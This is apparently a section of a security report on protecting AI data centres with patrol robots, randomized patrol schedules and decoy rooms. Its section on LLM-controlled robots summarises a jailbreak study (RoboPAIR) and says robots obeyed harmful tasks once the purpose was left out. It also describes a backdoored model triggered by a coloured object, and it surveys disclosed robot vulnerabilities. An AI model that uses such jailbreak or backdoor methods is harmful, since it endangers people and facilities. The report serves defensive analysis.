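The Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer “Robot” Patrol Technology* estimated that MDARS avoided more than $6 million in infrastructure costs and saved $1 million a year on guards and maintenance. The infrastructure figure is plausible, since fixed sensors at a remote site need power and data cables. But NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010) announced savings of millions of dollars only four days after the first robot started work, so these savings were forecasts.

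The Army began an operational evaluation of four MDARS vehicles at a Nevada munitions depot in 2004, but the department's account does not use the findings. It also does not report how many staged intruders the vehicles detected, or how often they raised nuisance alarms or broke down. A buyer today would need those figures more than an estimate of savings.

### Prices and savings

According to *Data Centers Are Deploying $175,000 Robot Dogs for Security* (Small, 2026), Ghost Robotics charges at least $165,000 for a Vision 60, and Boston Dynamics charges $175,000 to $300,000 for a Spot. Vendors compare these prices with about $150,000 a year for a human guard. Small reports that Boston Dynamics says customers typically recover the cost within two years, while Jacobs reports the company's figure as 18 months. All of these figures come from companies that sell robots.

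The $150,000 guard figure is hard to interpret. It could be the annual cost of one employee or of a whole round-the-clock post, which takes about 4.2 full-time staff. If it is for one employee, the post costs $630,000 a year, or about $72 an hour, which seems high. If it is for the whole post, the cost is about $17 an hour, which seems low for wages and benefits together.

Ghost Robotics appears to use "guard" to mean one employee, not a post staffed around the clock. eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers* quotes its chief growth officer comparing two guards, at a combined $300,000 a year, with one guard and a robot. On that basis, a $300,000 robot that replaces one guard pays for itself in two years. If it replaced a round-the-clock post, it would pay for itself in less than six months. Even at the highest price, the vendors' payback claims imply that a robot replaces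 only a quarter to a third of a post.

The comparison also leaves out the people who monitor the robot. Keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes another 4.2 staff. At the same wages, and with each operator monitoring ten robots, this adds $63,000 a year to the cost of each robot and raises the payback time for a $300,000 robot from two years to about three and a half. A site that already staffs a control room may pay less if its operators have time to spare.

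Bayer provides the most detailed customer figures. Its regional security lead claimed that each robot saves $90,000 a year, counting wages, benefits, fuel and vehicle maintenance. Each robot is on duty for 112 hours a week and replaces two eight-hour guard shifts a day, which would take 2.8 full-time staff. It walks for only 60 to 70 of those hours, but guards don't walk continuously either, and Bayer found the robot covered the campus more often than a guard in a truck. Bayer kept human guards to respond to events and patrol more remote areas.

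Novva uses its robots in addition to human security. Swenson said each robot costs around $200,000, including equipment and maintenance, and that the company had hired people to program the missions. If an AI company cut its response force to pay for robots, it could see intruders more clearly but have too few people to stop them.

Some robots will soon be much cheaper. Amazon's Ring plans to ship a patrol robot for businesses on 16 December 2026 at $999.99, according to Boston 25 News' *‘New era of security’* (2026). A low price won't help if the robot can't cross gravel or work through the winter, but indoor patrols may not need a very expensive machine.

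### How much of a fence one robot can watch

Suppose one robot patrols a 3-kilometre perimeter at 1 metre a second, slightly slower than the three-mile-per-hour office robots described in *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023). It passes each point every 50 minutes. If an intruder starts at a random moment and needs five minutes to get through the fence, the robot has a 10% chance of passing during the breach.

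More generally, suppose n evenly spaced robots move at speed v around a perimeter of length L. The chance that one of them passes during a breach lasting time t is

$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{n\,v\,t}{L}\right)$$

A camera that can recognise a person 50 metres ahead or behind extends the useful time by 100 seconds and raises the chance to about 13%. Time spent charging would lower the original 10% to about 4% if the robot walked for only 65 hours a week, as on Bayer's schedule. At MDARS's top speed, a lap would take less than six minutes and the chance would rise to about 89%, provided the sensors worked well at that speed.

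The operator would need ten walking robots, evenly spaced and never stopping to charge, to guarantee that one passes during every five-minute breach. At Novva's figure of $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million.

A single robot adds little to a good fence sensor. If the sensor detects 80% of intruders and the robot independently detects 10%, together they detect 82%. The robot may still find a hole in the fence within 45 minutes of the intruder getting through. This could be early enough to catch a thief who needs an hour to remove equipment, but probably too late to stop a saboteur whose target is just inside the fence.

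Robots are more useful for assessment, if they can reach the alarm quickly. A robot at a random point on this perimeter is on average 750 metres from an alarm and needs twelve and a half minutes to walk there. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers the same distance in 50 seconds. Before the guards arrive, it can show the operator whether a person or a fox set off the sensor, so the guards spend less time on nuisance alarms. However, the timing of Asylon's drone deployments depends on approval from the US aviation regulator, and a storm that sets off the fence sensors may also keep the drone on the ground.

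### Making patrols unpredictable

The 10% figure applies only if the intruder doesn't know the timetable. Someone who has learned it can start just after the robot passes, and the patrol will then have almost no chance of detecting them. *Intro to Robotic Perimeter Security*, a guide by Asylon employee Hodgens, recommends frequent checks on a "slightly variable schedule". Slight variation may not be enough. If the robot always passes a gate between ten and twenty past the hour, an intruder who needs five minutes can start at twenty-five past.

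The robot's arrival time has to vary across the whole interval between patrols to restore the 10% chance. Randomness prevents the intruder from choosing a gap in advance, though it doesn't increase total coverage. It offers less protection if a lookout can see the robot. The robot needs about 25 minutes to return from the far side of the site, so the operator still needs fixed sensors on the fence.

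Some places also deserve more patrols than others. Suppose a site has two gates, one worth 3 to an intruder and the other worth 1, and a single patrol that can guard only one at a time. The patrol always stops an intruder at the gate it is guarding, and an intruder who is stopped gains nothing. If the patrol spends a share p of its time at the more valuable gate, the intruder's best expected gain is

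$$G=\max\{3(1-p),\;p\}$$

If the patrol splits its time evenly between the two gates, the intruder attacks the more valuable one and expects to gain 1.5. If the patrol always guards that gate, the intruder attacks the other and gains 1. The patrol does best by guarding the more valuable gate 75% of the time, which reduces the intruder's expected gain to 0.75 at either gate. In this example, an evenly random patrol is worse than a predictable one.

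Knowing the 75% figure doesn't help the intruder unless they also know where the patrol will be at a particular time. In this example, randomising helps only when the patrol stops more than two-thirds of the intruders it meets. If it stops only half, it should always guard the more valuable gate, because the intruder will prefer that gate even when it is guarded.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

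In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this kind of weighted randomness to place vehicle checkpoints, an early field use of the method. They used a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), and started using it for dog patrols that November. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program.

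ARMOR models security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. The police commit to a set of probabilities, and the attacker learns these but not the arrangement for a particular day. Because the police don't know who will attack, the program considers several types of attacker with different aims and abilities. It maximises

$$\sum_l p_l\sum_i\sum_j R^l_{ij}\,x_i\,q^l_j$$

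Here p_l is the probability of facing attacker type l, and x_i is the share of the time that the police use arrangement i. R is the police's payoff when that attacker makes attack j against that arrangement. q is 1 for the attack with the highest expected payoff for the attacker and 0 for every other attack. The program then draws a schedule at random using the probabilities it has calculated. For example, if two of three possible checkpoints are much more valuable than the third, it might guard those two together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time.

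In tests with the model, three dog teams on weighted schedules did better than six teams assigned with equal probability. The tests scored the schedules using ARMOR's own assumptions about what each target was worth, so they could not show whether those assumptions were right.

Misjudging the value of targets can remove the whole benefit of weighting patrols by value. If the less valuable gate in the earlier example is really worth 2, a patrol that still uses the 75% split lets the intruder expect a gain of 1.5, the same as with an even split. The best split would reduce that to 1.2. An AI company would have to judge the relative value of a loading dock and a transformer yard with few past attacks to guide it.

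Before ARMOR, the airport police alternated their checkpoints, a pattern an observer could learn. The evidence from the airport is encouraging but weak. Officers made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring in weapons, and a police chief cited the program as a reason the airport was safer. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

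People can also undermine a random schedule. ARMOR lets officers require or forbid a checkpoint because they may have information that the program lacks. Frequent changes make the probabilities very different from the calculated ones, so the program warns officers about some changes but does not block them. Dog handlers preferred a version that left them some freedom over an early one that planned their patrols in great detail.

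A robot will follow a random patrol schedule exactly, without slipping into a habitual route. The operator still has to keep the schedule secret, since an insider could pass a week's timetable to an intruder. Choosing each route at random just before the robot leaves its dock would give the insider much less to reveal.

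## How guard robots can be hijacked or misled

A patrol robot will follow an intruder's orders if its software accepts them. The public evidence on how this could happen comes mostly from security researchers testing robots in their possession. They have concentrated on cheap models from Unitree, a Chinese maker, whereas the robots named in published accounts of data-centre patrols are Boston Dynamics' Spot and Ghost Robotics' Vision 60. The Unitree cases are useful examples of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is in other models.

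### The wireless link

A robot on patrol needs radio to send pictures and receive orders. Many robots also have Bluetooth, a short-range radio, which helps the buyer connect them to Wi-Fi. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in this set-up that gave an attacker complete control of Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes two basic mistakes. The robots relied on built-in encryption keys that Makris had already published, and they did not check whether incoming network details contained commands.

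An infected robot could then search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris said a real attacker could install hidden software that copied data and blocked later updates. He also worried that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2, and said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

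Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them "in the near future".

Less than a year later, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found new Bluetooth flaws in the G1. Someone nearby could take full control of the robot without a password, partly because Unitree's cloud service would unlock any robot's key for any registered user. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attack could also spread from one G1 to another, although Laflamme tested it on only two robots in one room. Laflamme also disclosed a separate flaw that attackers on the robot's local network could exploit, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

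Unitree handled these reports much better. Within about two months, it had made the cloud service check who owned a robot. It also paid Laflamme $5,000. The faults in the robot's own software are harder to repair. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), nobody had confirmed a fixed version when Laflamme published in August 2026, and owners could still retrieve their own robot's key. Until Unitree fixes the faults, anyone with access to the owner's account, including an insider, could attack the robot.

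Vision 60 has also had some independent scrutiny, with poor results. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three flaws, one of them critical. The command link had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) adds three more, all high-severity. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, move it and trigger its emergency stop. An attacker could also join the operator's session unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

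Neither notice reports a fix or any known use of the flaws by attackers. The notices cover individual faults in particular software versions, so they are not a full assessment of the robot. Ghost Robotics may have fixed the flaws since, or may supply data centres with different software. A buyer should ask the company to confirm in writing whether either is the case.

No independent security assessment of Boston Dynamics' Spot robot appears to be public. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares six commercial platforms but relies on published documents and disclosed flaws. The main source on Spot is therefore the company's own *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), which describes encryption keys unique to each robot, mandatory user accounts and the option of running the robots on an isolated network. The company says it designed Spot to resist remote attackers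 and most attackers with brief physical access, but warns that someone with unlimited time alone with a stolen robot might find a new way to access its data.

The lack of published flaws in Spot is only weak evidence that it is safe. Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they can afford them. The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, started at around $2,700, while Spot costs at least $175,000. That price would deter a hobbyist but not RAND's OC5 attacker. Sites may also use modified versions of Spot, such as Asylon's, and Boston Dynamics' description of its own software does not cover the additions.

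### The maker's cloud service

A cloud service that lets an owner reach a robot from anywhere may let other people reach it too. In 2025, researchers Makris and Finisterre found that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robots without telling buyers. Anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from those online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. An attacker could also control a robot if its owner had not changed the default password. The researchers found that robots at MIT, Princeton and other American universities could have been vulnerable at some point.

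Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's connection service. It shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reported that a second vulnerability remained. A US congressman called the backdoor intentional, but Makris could not tell whether it was deliberate or the result of careless programming. Intent matters when deciding whether to trust the company, but it matters less for a data centre's immediate security, since strangers could watch the video in either case.

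Newer models also send data out. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds, or 288 times a day, without notifying its operator. They nevertheless called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which is a bleak comment on the rest of the market. (Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot-security company, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but an operator can check this kind of finding by recording the robot's network traffic.)

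Finding such flaws is also getting easier. The security firm IOActive (2026) gave an AI system access to three consumer robots (a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner), with no documentation beyond their names. With some human guidance, the system found 38 vulnerabilities. An attacker could apply the same approach to a guard robot.

### Software updates

An attacker who can alter an update may be able to compromise every robot that installs it. Encrypting the update is not enough, because each robot needs the key to read it, and someone who takes a robot apart may find that key. If the key can also be used to create updates that other robots accept, the whole fleet is at risk. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the maker keeps the private key that signs updates, and each robot holds only a public key, which can check signatures but not produce them.

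INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that Unitree protected its robots' updates with key material that attackers could obtain. The weakness appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling in February 2026. At the time, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update onto a robot, so the weakness alone was not yet a complete attack.

Boston Dynamics signs its updates and lets customers decide when to install them. Its Spot robot also checks its software each time it starts. The company says a restart removes any temporary tampering, and that the robot refuses to operate if it finds a permanent change. Unitree's Go2 robot, by contrast, had a flaw that let an attacker's code survive restarts, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

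These checks do not cover extensions that customers add to the server that manages a group of Spots, which Boston Dynamics does not sign. A valid signature also does not protect a robot if the maker issues a faulty update or loses control of its signing key. An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by installing each update on one robot first and updating the others only after that robot has completed some test patrols.

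### Robots that take orders in plain language

Some robots use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn spoken or written instructions into movements. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Getting around that training is called jailbreaking.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on three systems, with a different level of access to each. They attempted seven harmful tasks on each system, trying each task five times per method. For the two physical robots, the tasks included entering a forbidden area, blocking an emergency exit and spying on people. The researchers' program, RoboPAIR, used one language model to write requests and others to judge the replies and check that the robot could carry them out.

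| System | Researchers' access | Success when asking directly | Success with fewer details | Success with RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model | Full, including the model's weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath's wheeled Jackal, with GPT-4o as planner | Partial | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree's Go2, with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

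The Dolphins test involved no car, so success meant a dangerous driving plan, while the Go2 physically carried out the actions. These language models are now old, so the 100% success rate is not an estimate for current robots.

The middle column probably has more lasting importance. The systems usually refused requests that mentioned a harmful purpose, but usually obeyed when the researchers left the purpose out. Robey and colleagues point out that whether a robot's action is harmful depends on the situation. For example, walking forward is safe unless someone is in the way.

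This is an even bigger problem for a guard robot. An order to wait at the loading dock is harmless on most nights, but very useful to someone climbing the fence on the other side of the site. Better training in refusing harmful requests won't help much, because the order contains nothing harmful. The robot's software has to check who gave the order and whether that person is allowed to change the patrol.

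Preset missions offer fewer openings for this kind of attack. But some robots now use language models to interpret camera images, and an attacker can mislead those models without speaking to the robot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys two other relevant kinds of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden rule in a model before the customer gets it. In one experiment, the model behaved normally until a particular coloured object came into view. In an interception attack, someone alters the messages between a robot and a model running in the cloud, so even if the model correctly orders the robot to stop, the robot could receive an order to continue.

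The survey also describes a defensive system that converts safety rules into formal logic, checks each plan against them and the robot's map, and repairs plans that break them. It cut unsafe actions from over 90% to under 2.5%, but an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 40 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator should therefore lock out a user after a few rejected orders and send someone to investigate. The final check also needs to run on the robot, since someone intercepting the connection could change a plan after it passed a check in the cloud.

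Other filters work closer to the motors. Sabouri describes control barrier functions, which allow the command closest to the requested one that keeps the robot safe:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

Here u_des is the requested command and u* is the one the robot carries out. The quantity h depends on the robot's state x and is negative when the robot is unsafe, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. For example, let h be the distance to the nearest person minus one metre, and let α be half of h per second. At three metres from a person, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre a second, but at 1.2 metres it must slow to 0.1 metres a second. This would limit injuries after a hijacking if the sensors still measured distance correctly, but it would not stop the robot from leaving the gate it was supposed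 to watch.

Researchers may also have paid too little attention to safety software. *Not an Accident* (2026) notes that work on humanoid robots has found flaws in Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and internal messaging, but few people have looked for weaknesses in the algorithms meant to keep the robots safe.

### Misleading the sensors

An intruder can also mislead or trap a robot by changing its surroundings, without touching its software. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of an arsonist who replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures of them, so that the surveillance robot reports that the extinguishers are in place. In another example, a criminal traps the robot by putting obstacles in its path. Both are illustrations rather than experiments. Neither attack requires knowledge of computers, and an attacker who can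 reach the patrol route may find them easier than breaking encryption.

Other sensors have similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues cite work on false laser readings that make a robot detect obstacles that aren't there, and on false voice commands that override the operator's instructions. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position could be harder to notice. For example, the robot might patrol the same stretch of fence twice but record that it had covered two different stretches.

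Sabouri classes the protections for a robot's radio links as ready for use in the field, but most defences against deceiving its perception as experimental. In one study he reviews, software detected attacks on a camera-based navigation system with 99.5% accuracy, but nobody had tested the software on a walking robot, whose camera shakes with every step. Only 15 of the roughly 130 publications in his survey offered peer-reviewed evidence from four-legged robots. The rest of the evidence came from cars, drones and factory machines, or from documents that nobody had independently checked.

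A site can reduce this risk without better algorithms. If a robot reports an obstacle, a guard can check the spot through a fixed camera before sending the robot another way. An intruder could still fool the camera, but would have to fool the robot at the same time. The operator can also compare the robot's reported position with the times it passes fixed points, and have guards check some of its findings in person, for example by touching a fire extinguisher to make sure it isn't a printed fake.

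### Why a hijacked guard is worse than an absent one

A hijacked guard robot can keep patrolling its route and reporting that all is well, so the control room may not know to send someone else, as it would if a human guard failed to turn up. *Adding Salt to Pepper* (Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni, 2018), a security assessment of a commercial humanoid robot, warns that a hacked robot can act as an insider threat. Like a human insider, it has permission to be there, so its presence raises no alarm.

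A guard robot also carries cameras, and often microphones, inside the fence. An attacker could use them to learn the guards' routines or watch an employee enter a PIN. The attacker may also be able to reach other computers through the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues showed in tests on the G1 that an AI agent running on the robot could progress from gathering information to preparing attacks on outside systems.

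The damage depends on how far the control room relies on the robot. In the earlier perimeter example, a fence sensor detected 80% of intruders and a robot raised the total to 82%. If the robot breaks down, detection falls back to 80%. But suppose the control room sends the robot to check the fence alarms and dismisses a share r of the real ones on its word alone. If an intruder controls the robot, the chance of detection becomes

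$$P_D=0.8\,(1-r)$$

With r at 75%, it falls to 20%. If the control room always believes the robot, it falls to zero, even though the fence sensor works perfectly.

A larger fleet does not necessarily reduce the risk. If two robots each have an independent 5% chance of falling under an intruder's control, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If they share the flaw that lets the intruder in, the chance of losing both is 5%, and the chance of losing all ten in a fleet of ten is the same. An attack that can spread from robot to robot makes this worse, because the intruder needs to get near only one of them.

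Buying different models does not always protect a site from a shared flaw. NVD records that Unitree's Go2, B2, G1 and H1 had the same Bluetooth flaw because they shared common firmware, the basic software built into a device. A single attack method could therefore work against a mixed fleet of Unitree dogs and humanoids. A site that used both Spot and Asylon's DroneDog would have some of the same problem, since DroneDog is a modified Spot.

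Robots from two unrelated makers are less likely to fail together, but they give the site more ways to lose information. With the same 5% risk for each, the chance that an intruder controls at least one robot rises to 9.75%, and one is enough to film the inside of the site. An operator worried mainly about sabotage might accept this to have a second robot that still raises the alarm. An operator worried mainly about secrecy might do better to buy one well-tested model and keep it away from sensitive areas.

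### Limiting what a robot can do

The easiest precaution is to give robots their own network, with no route to the door controllers, the alarm system or the machines that hold the weights. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to use isolated Wi-Fi and disable Bluetooth, but added that owners had to hack the robot to secure it properly. Isolation blocks attacks through the maker's cloud service and limits how far an intruder can get from a compromised robot. It doesn't stop someone within radio range from attacking the robot directly. Exploiting the Vision 60 flaws disclosed in 2026 required access to the local network, so a weak Wi-Fi password could expose the robot even on an isolated network.

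An operator who cuts a robot's outside connection loses remote monitoring by a company such as Asylon and any language model that runs in the cloud. The operator then needs on-site staff to do that work, which reduces the savings that made the robot attractive.

Fixed sensors should report to the control room over separate cables, and the robot should be able to add an alarm but never cancel one. An intruder who hijacks the robot can then silence only the robot's own alarms. The same rule protects other sensors from mistakes by person-detection software. The control room should also treat a lost connection to the robot as an alarm, because an intruder may find it easier to jam the radio than to take control of the robot.

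The robot should need a person's approval for a few important actions, such as leaving the planned route, switching off a camera or accepting new software. Requests should be rare enough that staff still read them. The person also needs evidence from a source other than the robot, since its video confirms very little if an intruder controls it. If staff think someone has hijacked the robot, they need a way to cut its power that doesn't use the radio link. The Vision 60 flaws disclosed in 2026 gave attackers access to the emergency stop command and let them lock out the operator.

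### No wireless robots in the Red Zone

The SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices would keep any patrol robot that depends on Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile network out of the most sensitive rooms, which would avoid most of these problems there. Thiergart and colleagues list the ban as a measure against leaking electromagnetic signals, not robot hijacking. The draft also treats compromised AI models as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against misaligned models to later versions.

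A maker could remove the radios and let the robot exchange data through a cable in its dock, but the robot would then have to store what it saw until the end of each patrol. If a patrol took 20 minutes and the robot passed an intruder halfway through, the control room would find out ten minutes later, which is twice the draft's response time for open storage. The robot would still need an exemption from the draft's ban on cameras and microphones, and guards would have to keep it from leaving the Red Zone with recordings on board. A robot on a rail with a permanent cable could report at once, but only from places the rail reached, and the motion detectors that the draft already requires can report from those places just as quickly.

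## Decoy rooms and false targets

An operator can mislead intruders, usually with a decoy, which is a false target built to draw, delay or reveal them. Researchers have tested decoys on computer networks and in imitation smart homes, and the US government once planned them on a vast scale for nuclear missiles. None of this work involved a data centre, so applying it to AI facilities requires some inference. An operator would have good reason to keep a decoy hall secret, so a lack of public examples would be only weak evidence that none exist.

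### Hiding the real and showing the false

*Improving Security using Deception* (Almeshekah, Spafford and Atallah, 2013) borrows from military theory the distinction between hiding the real and showing the false. An unmarked building only hides something, while a false vault gives the intruder something to attack. People often group such measures together as "deception", although they do different jobs.

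| Measure | Does it divert? | Does it delay? | Does it detect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment, such as an unmarked building | No, it offers nothing else to attack | It lengthens the intruder's planning | No |
| Decoy room or rack | Yes, if the intruder takes it for the real one | Yes, while the intruder opens and examines it | Only if it has a sensor |
| Digital decoy, such as false weight files | Yes, if the thief takes it for the real model | Yes, while the thief copies and tests it | Only if the system reports access |
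| Tripwire, such as a cabinet nobody needs to open | No | No | Yes |

Concealment delays attackers before any alarm sounds, so it does not give guards more time to respond once a break-in starts. It may still discourage amateurs, and it forces other attackers to do reconnaissance that somebody might notice. However, a large AI site is hard to hide because of its size and power lines.

False weight files are useful mainly when a facility limits how fast data can leave. At the earlier example's cap of one megabyte per second, a thief who first copied a one-terabyte decoy would lose eleven and a half days. But a thief can test a model by running it. A file of random numbers would produce nonsense, and a more convincing decoy, such as an older model, would give the thief something of value.

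Almeshekah and colleagues describe an experiment in which defenders planted false information after attackers had stolen genuine information. The attackers trusted the false version and discounted what they had stolen. This would be hard to repeat with model weights, since a thief with two models can compare their answers.

A tripwire produces few false alarms because almost nobody has an innocent reason to touch it. Suppose staff open a decoy cabinet by mistake once a year, and one intruder opens it in five years. One alarm in six is then real, compared with about one in 365,000 at the illustrative site with 200 sensors. A tripwire can also catch an insider who can enter the room without setting off an alarm but has no work order for that cabinet. It works only if the intruder touches it, so its position matters a great deal.

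### Searching identical rooms

Suppose a site has N rooms that look the same from outside, and only one is real. An intruder who opens them in random order is equally likely to open any number of false rooms from zero to N − 1 before finding the real one. The average is (N − 1)/2. If each false room takes time d to open and search, and has a chance a of raising an alarm, the average added delay and the chance of at least one alarm before the intruder reaches the real room are

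$$E[D]=\frac{N-1}{2}\,d\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_A=1-\frac{1-(1-a)^N}{N\,a}$$

Suppose guards take five minutes to respond, the SL5 draft's limit for open storage. An intruder needs four minutes in each room, and the sensor on each door detects 80% of entries. With only one room, the guards arrive at least a minute too late. With decoys, they arrive in time whenever a sensor on a false room detects the intruder, who then still needs at least eight minutes to finish in that room and the real one.

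| Rooms | Average false rooms opened | Average added delay | Chance that the first choice is the real room | Chance that guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 minutes | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 minutes | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 8 minutes | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 18 minutes | 10% | 87.5% |

Decoys are less dependable than the average delay suggests. With five rooms, the average is eight minutes, well over what the guards need, but one intruder in five goes straight to the real room and loses no time. Even if sensors detected every entry, the guards would arrive in time in only 80% of cases.

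A second barrier inside the single real room, adding two minutes of delay after the door sensor, would also raise the share of intruders stopped to 80%. It would probably cost less than four extra rooms and would work just as well against an intruder who knew everything about the site. Decoys make more sense once the operator has built a good barrier. Five rooms that each have the extra barrier would stop about 95% of intruders, because an alarm at the real room would also come early enough.

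The calculation assumes one group that stays together. If five people open all five rooms at once, an alarm is almost certain, but the attack still takes only four minutes and the guards arrive late. RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers have enough people to try this, although getting five teams into the building is harder than getting one in.

### Clues and insiders

The arithmetic changes quickly when the rooms are not quite identical. With two rooms and a clue that points to the real one with probability q, an intruder who follows the clue opens the false room first with probability 1 − q. The average added delay is therefore

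$$E[D]=(1-q)\,d$$

With the same four-minute room, a clue no better than chance (q = 0.5) leaves an average delay of two minutes. A clue that is right 90% of the time cuts the average to 24 seconds. The decoy does not delay an insider who knows which room is real.

Several weak clues together can identify the real room as well as one strong clue can. If nine independent clues are each right 70% of the time, the room that most of them point to is the real one about 90% of the time. In practice, clues are rarely independent (a room that uses more power also gives off more heat), so combining them helps less than this calculation suggests. Even so, an operator who disguises only the most obvious difference between the real room and a decoy may achieve very little.

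The secret is also hard to keep when many people know it. If 50 people know which room is real, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 40%. With five people, it is about 5%. Electricians, cleaners and network engineers can all find out which room is real without anyone telling them.

An operator can lengthen the delay by planting false clues. If a clue sends the intruder to the false room nine times out of ten, the average delay rises to 3.6 minutes, nearly twice the delay from random guessing. A decoy that looks more attractive than the real target can therefore delay an intruder longer than an exact copy can.

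### Professional attackers against decoys

The best evidence comes from a series of US experiments in which "red teamers", people paid to test networks by attacking them, faced networks with decoy computers. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarises the series, including a pilot in which one three-person team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart.

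The team did not know about the decoys on its first attempt. It aimed 83% of its exploits (attempts to break in through a software flaw) at them, although they made up only 19% of the machines. On average, a decoy drew about 21 times as many exploits as a real computer. The team targeted the machines that looked most vulnerable, and when its exploits failed, it blamed its typing or its tools.

Before the next attempt, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team became more cautious and switched to a different type of machine, but still could not tell real machines from decoys. On the third attempt, the researchers warned the team of decoys when there were none. The team confidently labelled some real machines as fakes and never worked out that the warning was false.

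For the last attempt, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. The decoys were still harder to identify than the team expected. But the team now knew what triggered an alert and avoided detection, though it had to use slower, older methods. Knowing how decoys raise the alarm is therefore much more useful to an attacker than knowing that they exist, and a company's own security staff would know both.

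One team that learns from each attempt can't provide strong evidence. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses a much larger experiment, the Tularosa Study. In it, 139 professionals each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network, and the paper analyses data from 123 of them. Every network had 50 real computers, and some also had 50 decoys that answered scans convincingly but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was.

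| Network and instructions | Participants analysed | Average successful exploits reported |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 |

The difference between networks with and without decoys was statistically significant. Six participants on networks with decoys stole valuable files, compared with 13 on networks without them, although the result for stolen files narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

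On networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that named a machine named a decoy. Decoys made up half of the machines, so a random search would have produced about the same result. The decoys in this experiment seem to have worked mainly because there were many of them, whereas the ones in the pilot looked like easy targets.

The detection result is more impressive, because every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This happened partly because attackers scan whole networks to see what is there, and those scans reach the decoys too. The nearest equivalent in a building would be an intruder who tried every door handle in the corridor.

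The effect of the warning is harder to interpret. When decoys were present, warned participants aimed exploits at an average of 3.4 of them, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants, and set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Some seem to have gone looking for the deception. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning held people back. It could also mean that warned participants were more suspicious of machines that behaved oddly, which would be a small success for the attackers.

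Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. The participant reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a decoy computer). The results give little support to the common belief that decoys stop working once attackers hear about them.

Warning participants about deception when there were no decoys had no statistically significant effect on their performance. A few did blame their failures on deception that wasn't there, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy for the bluff to work well. An operator shouldn't rely on signs warning of false rooms unless the facility has some.

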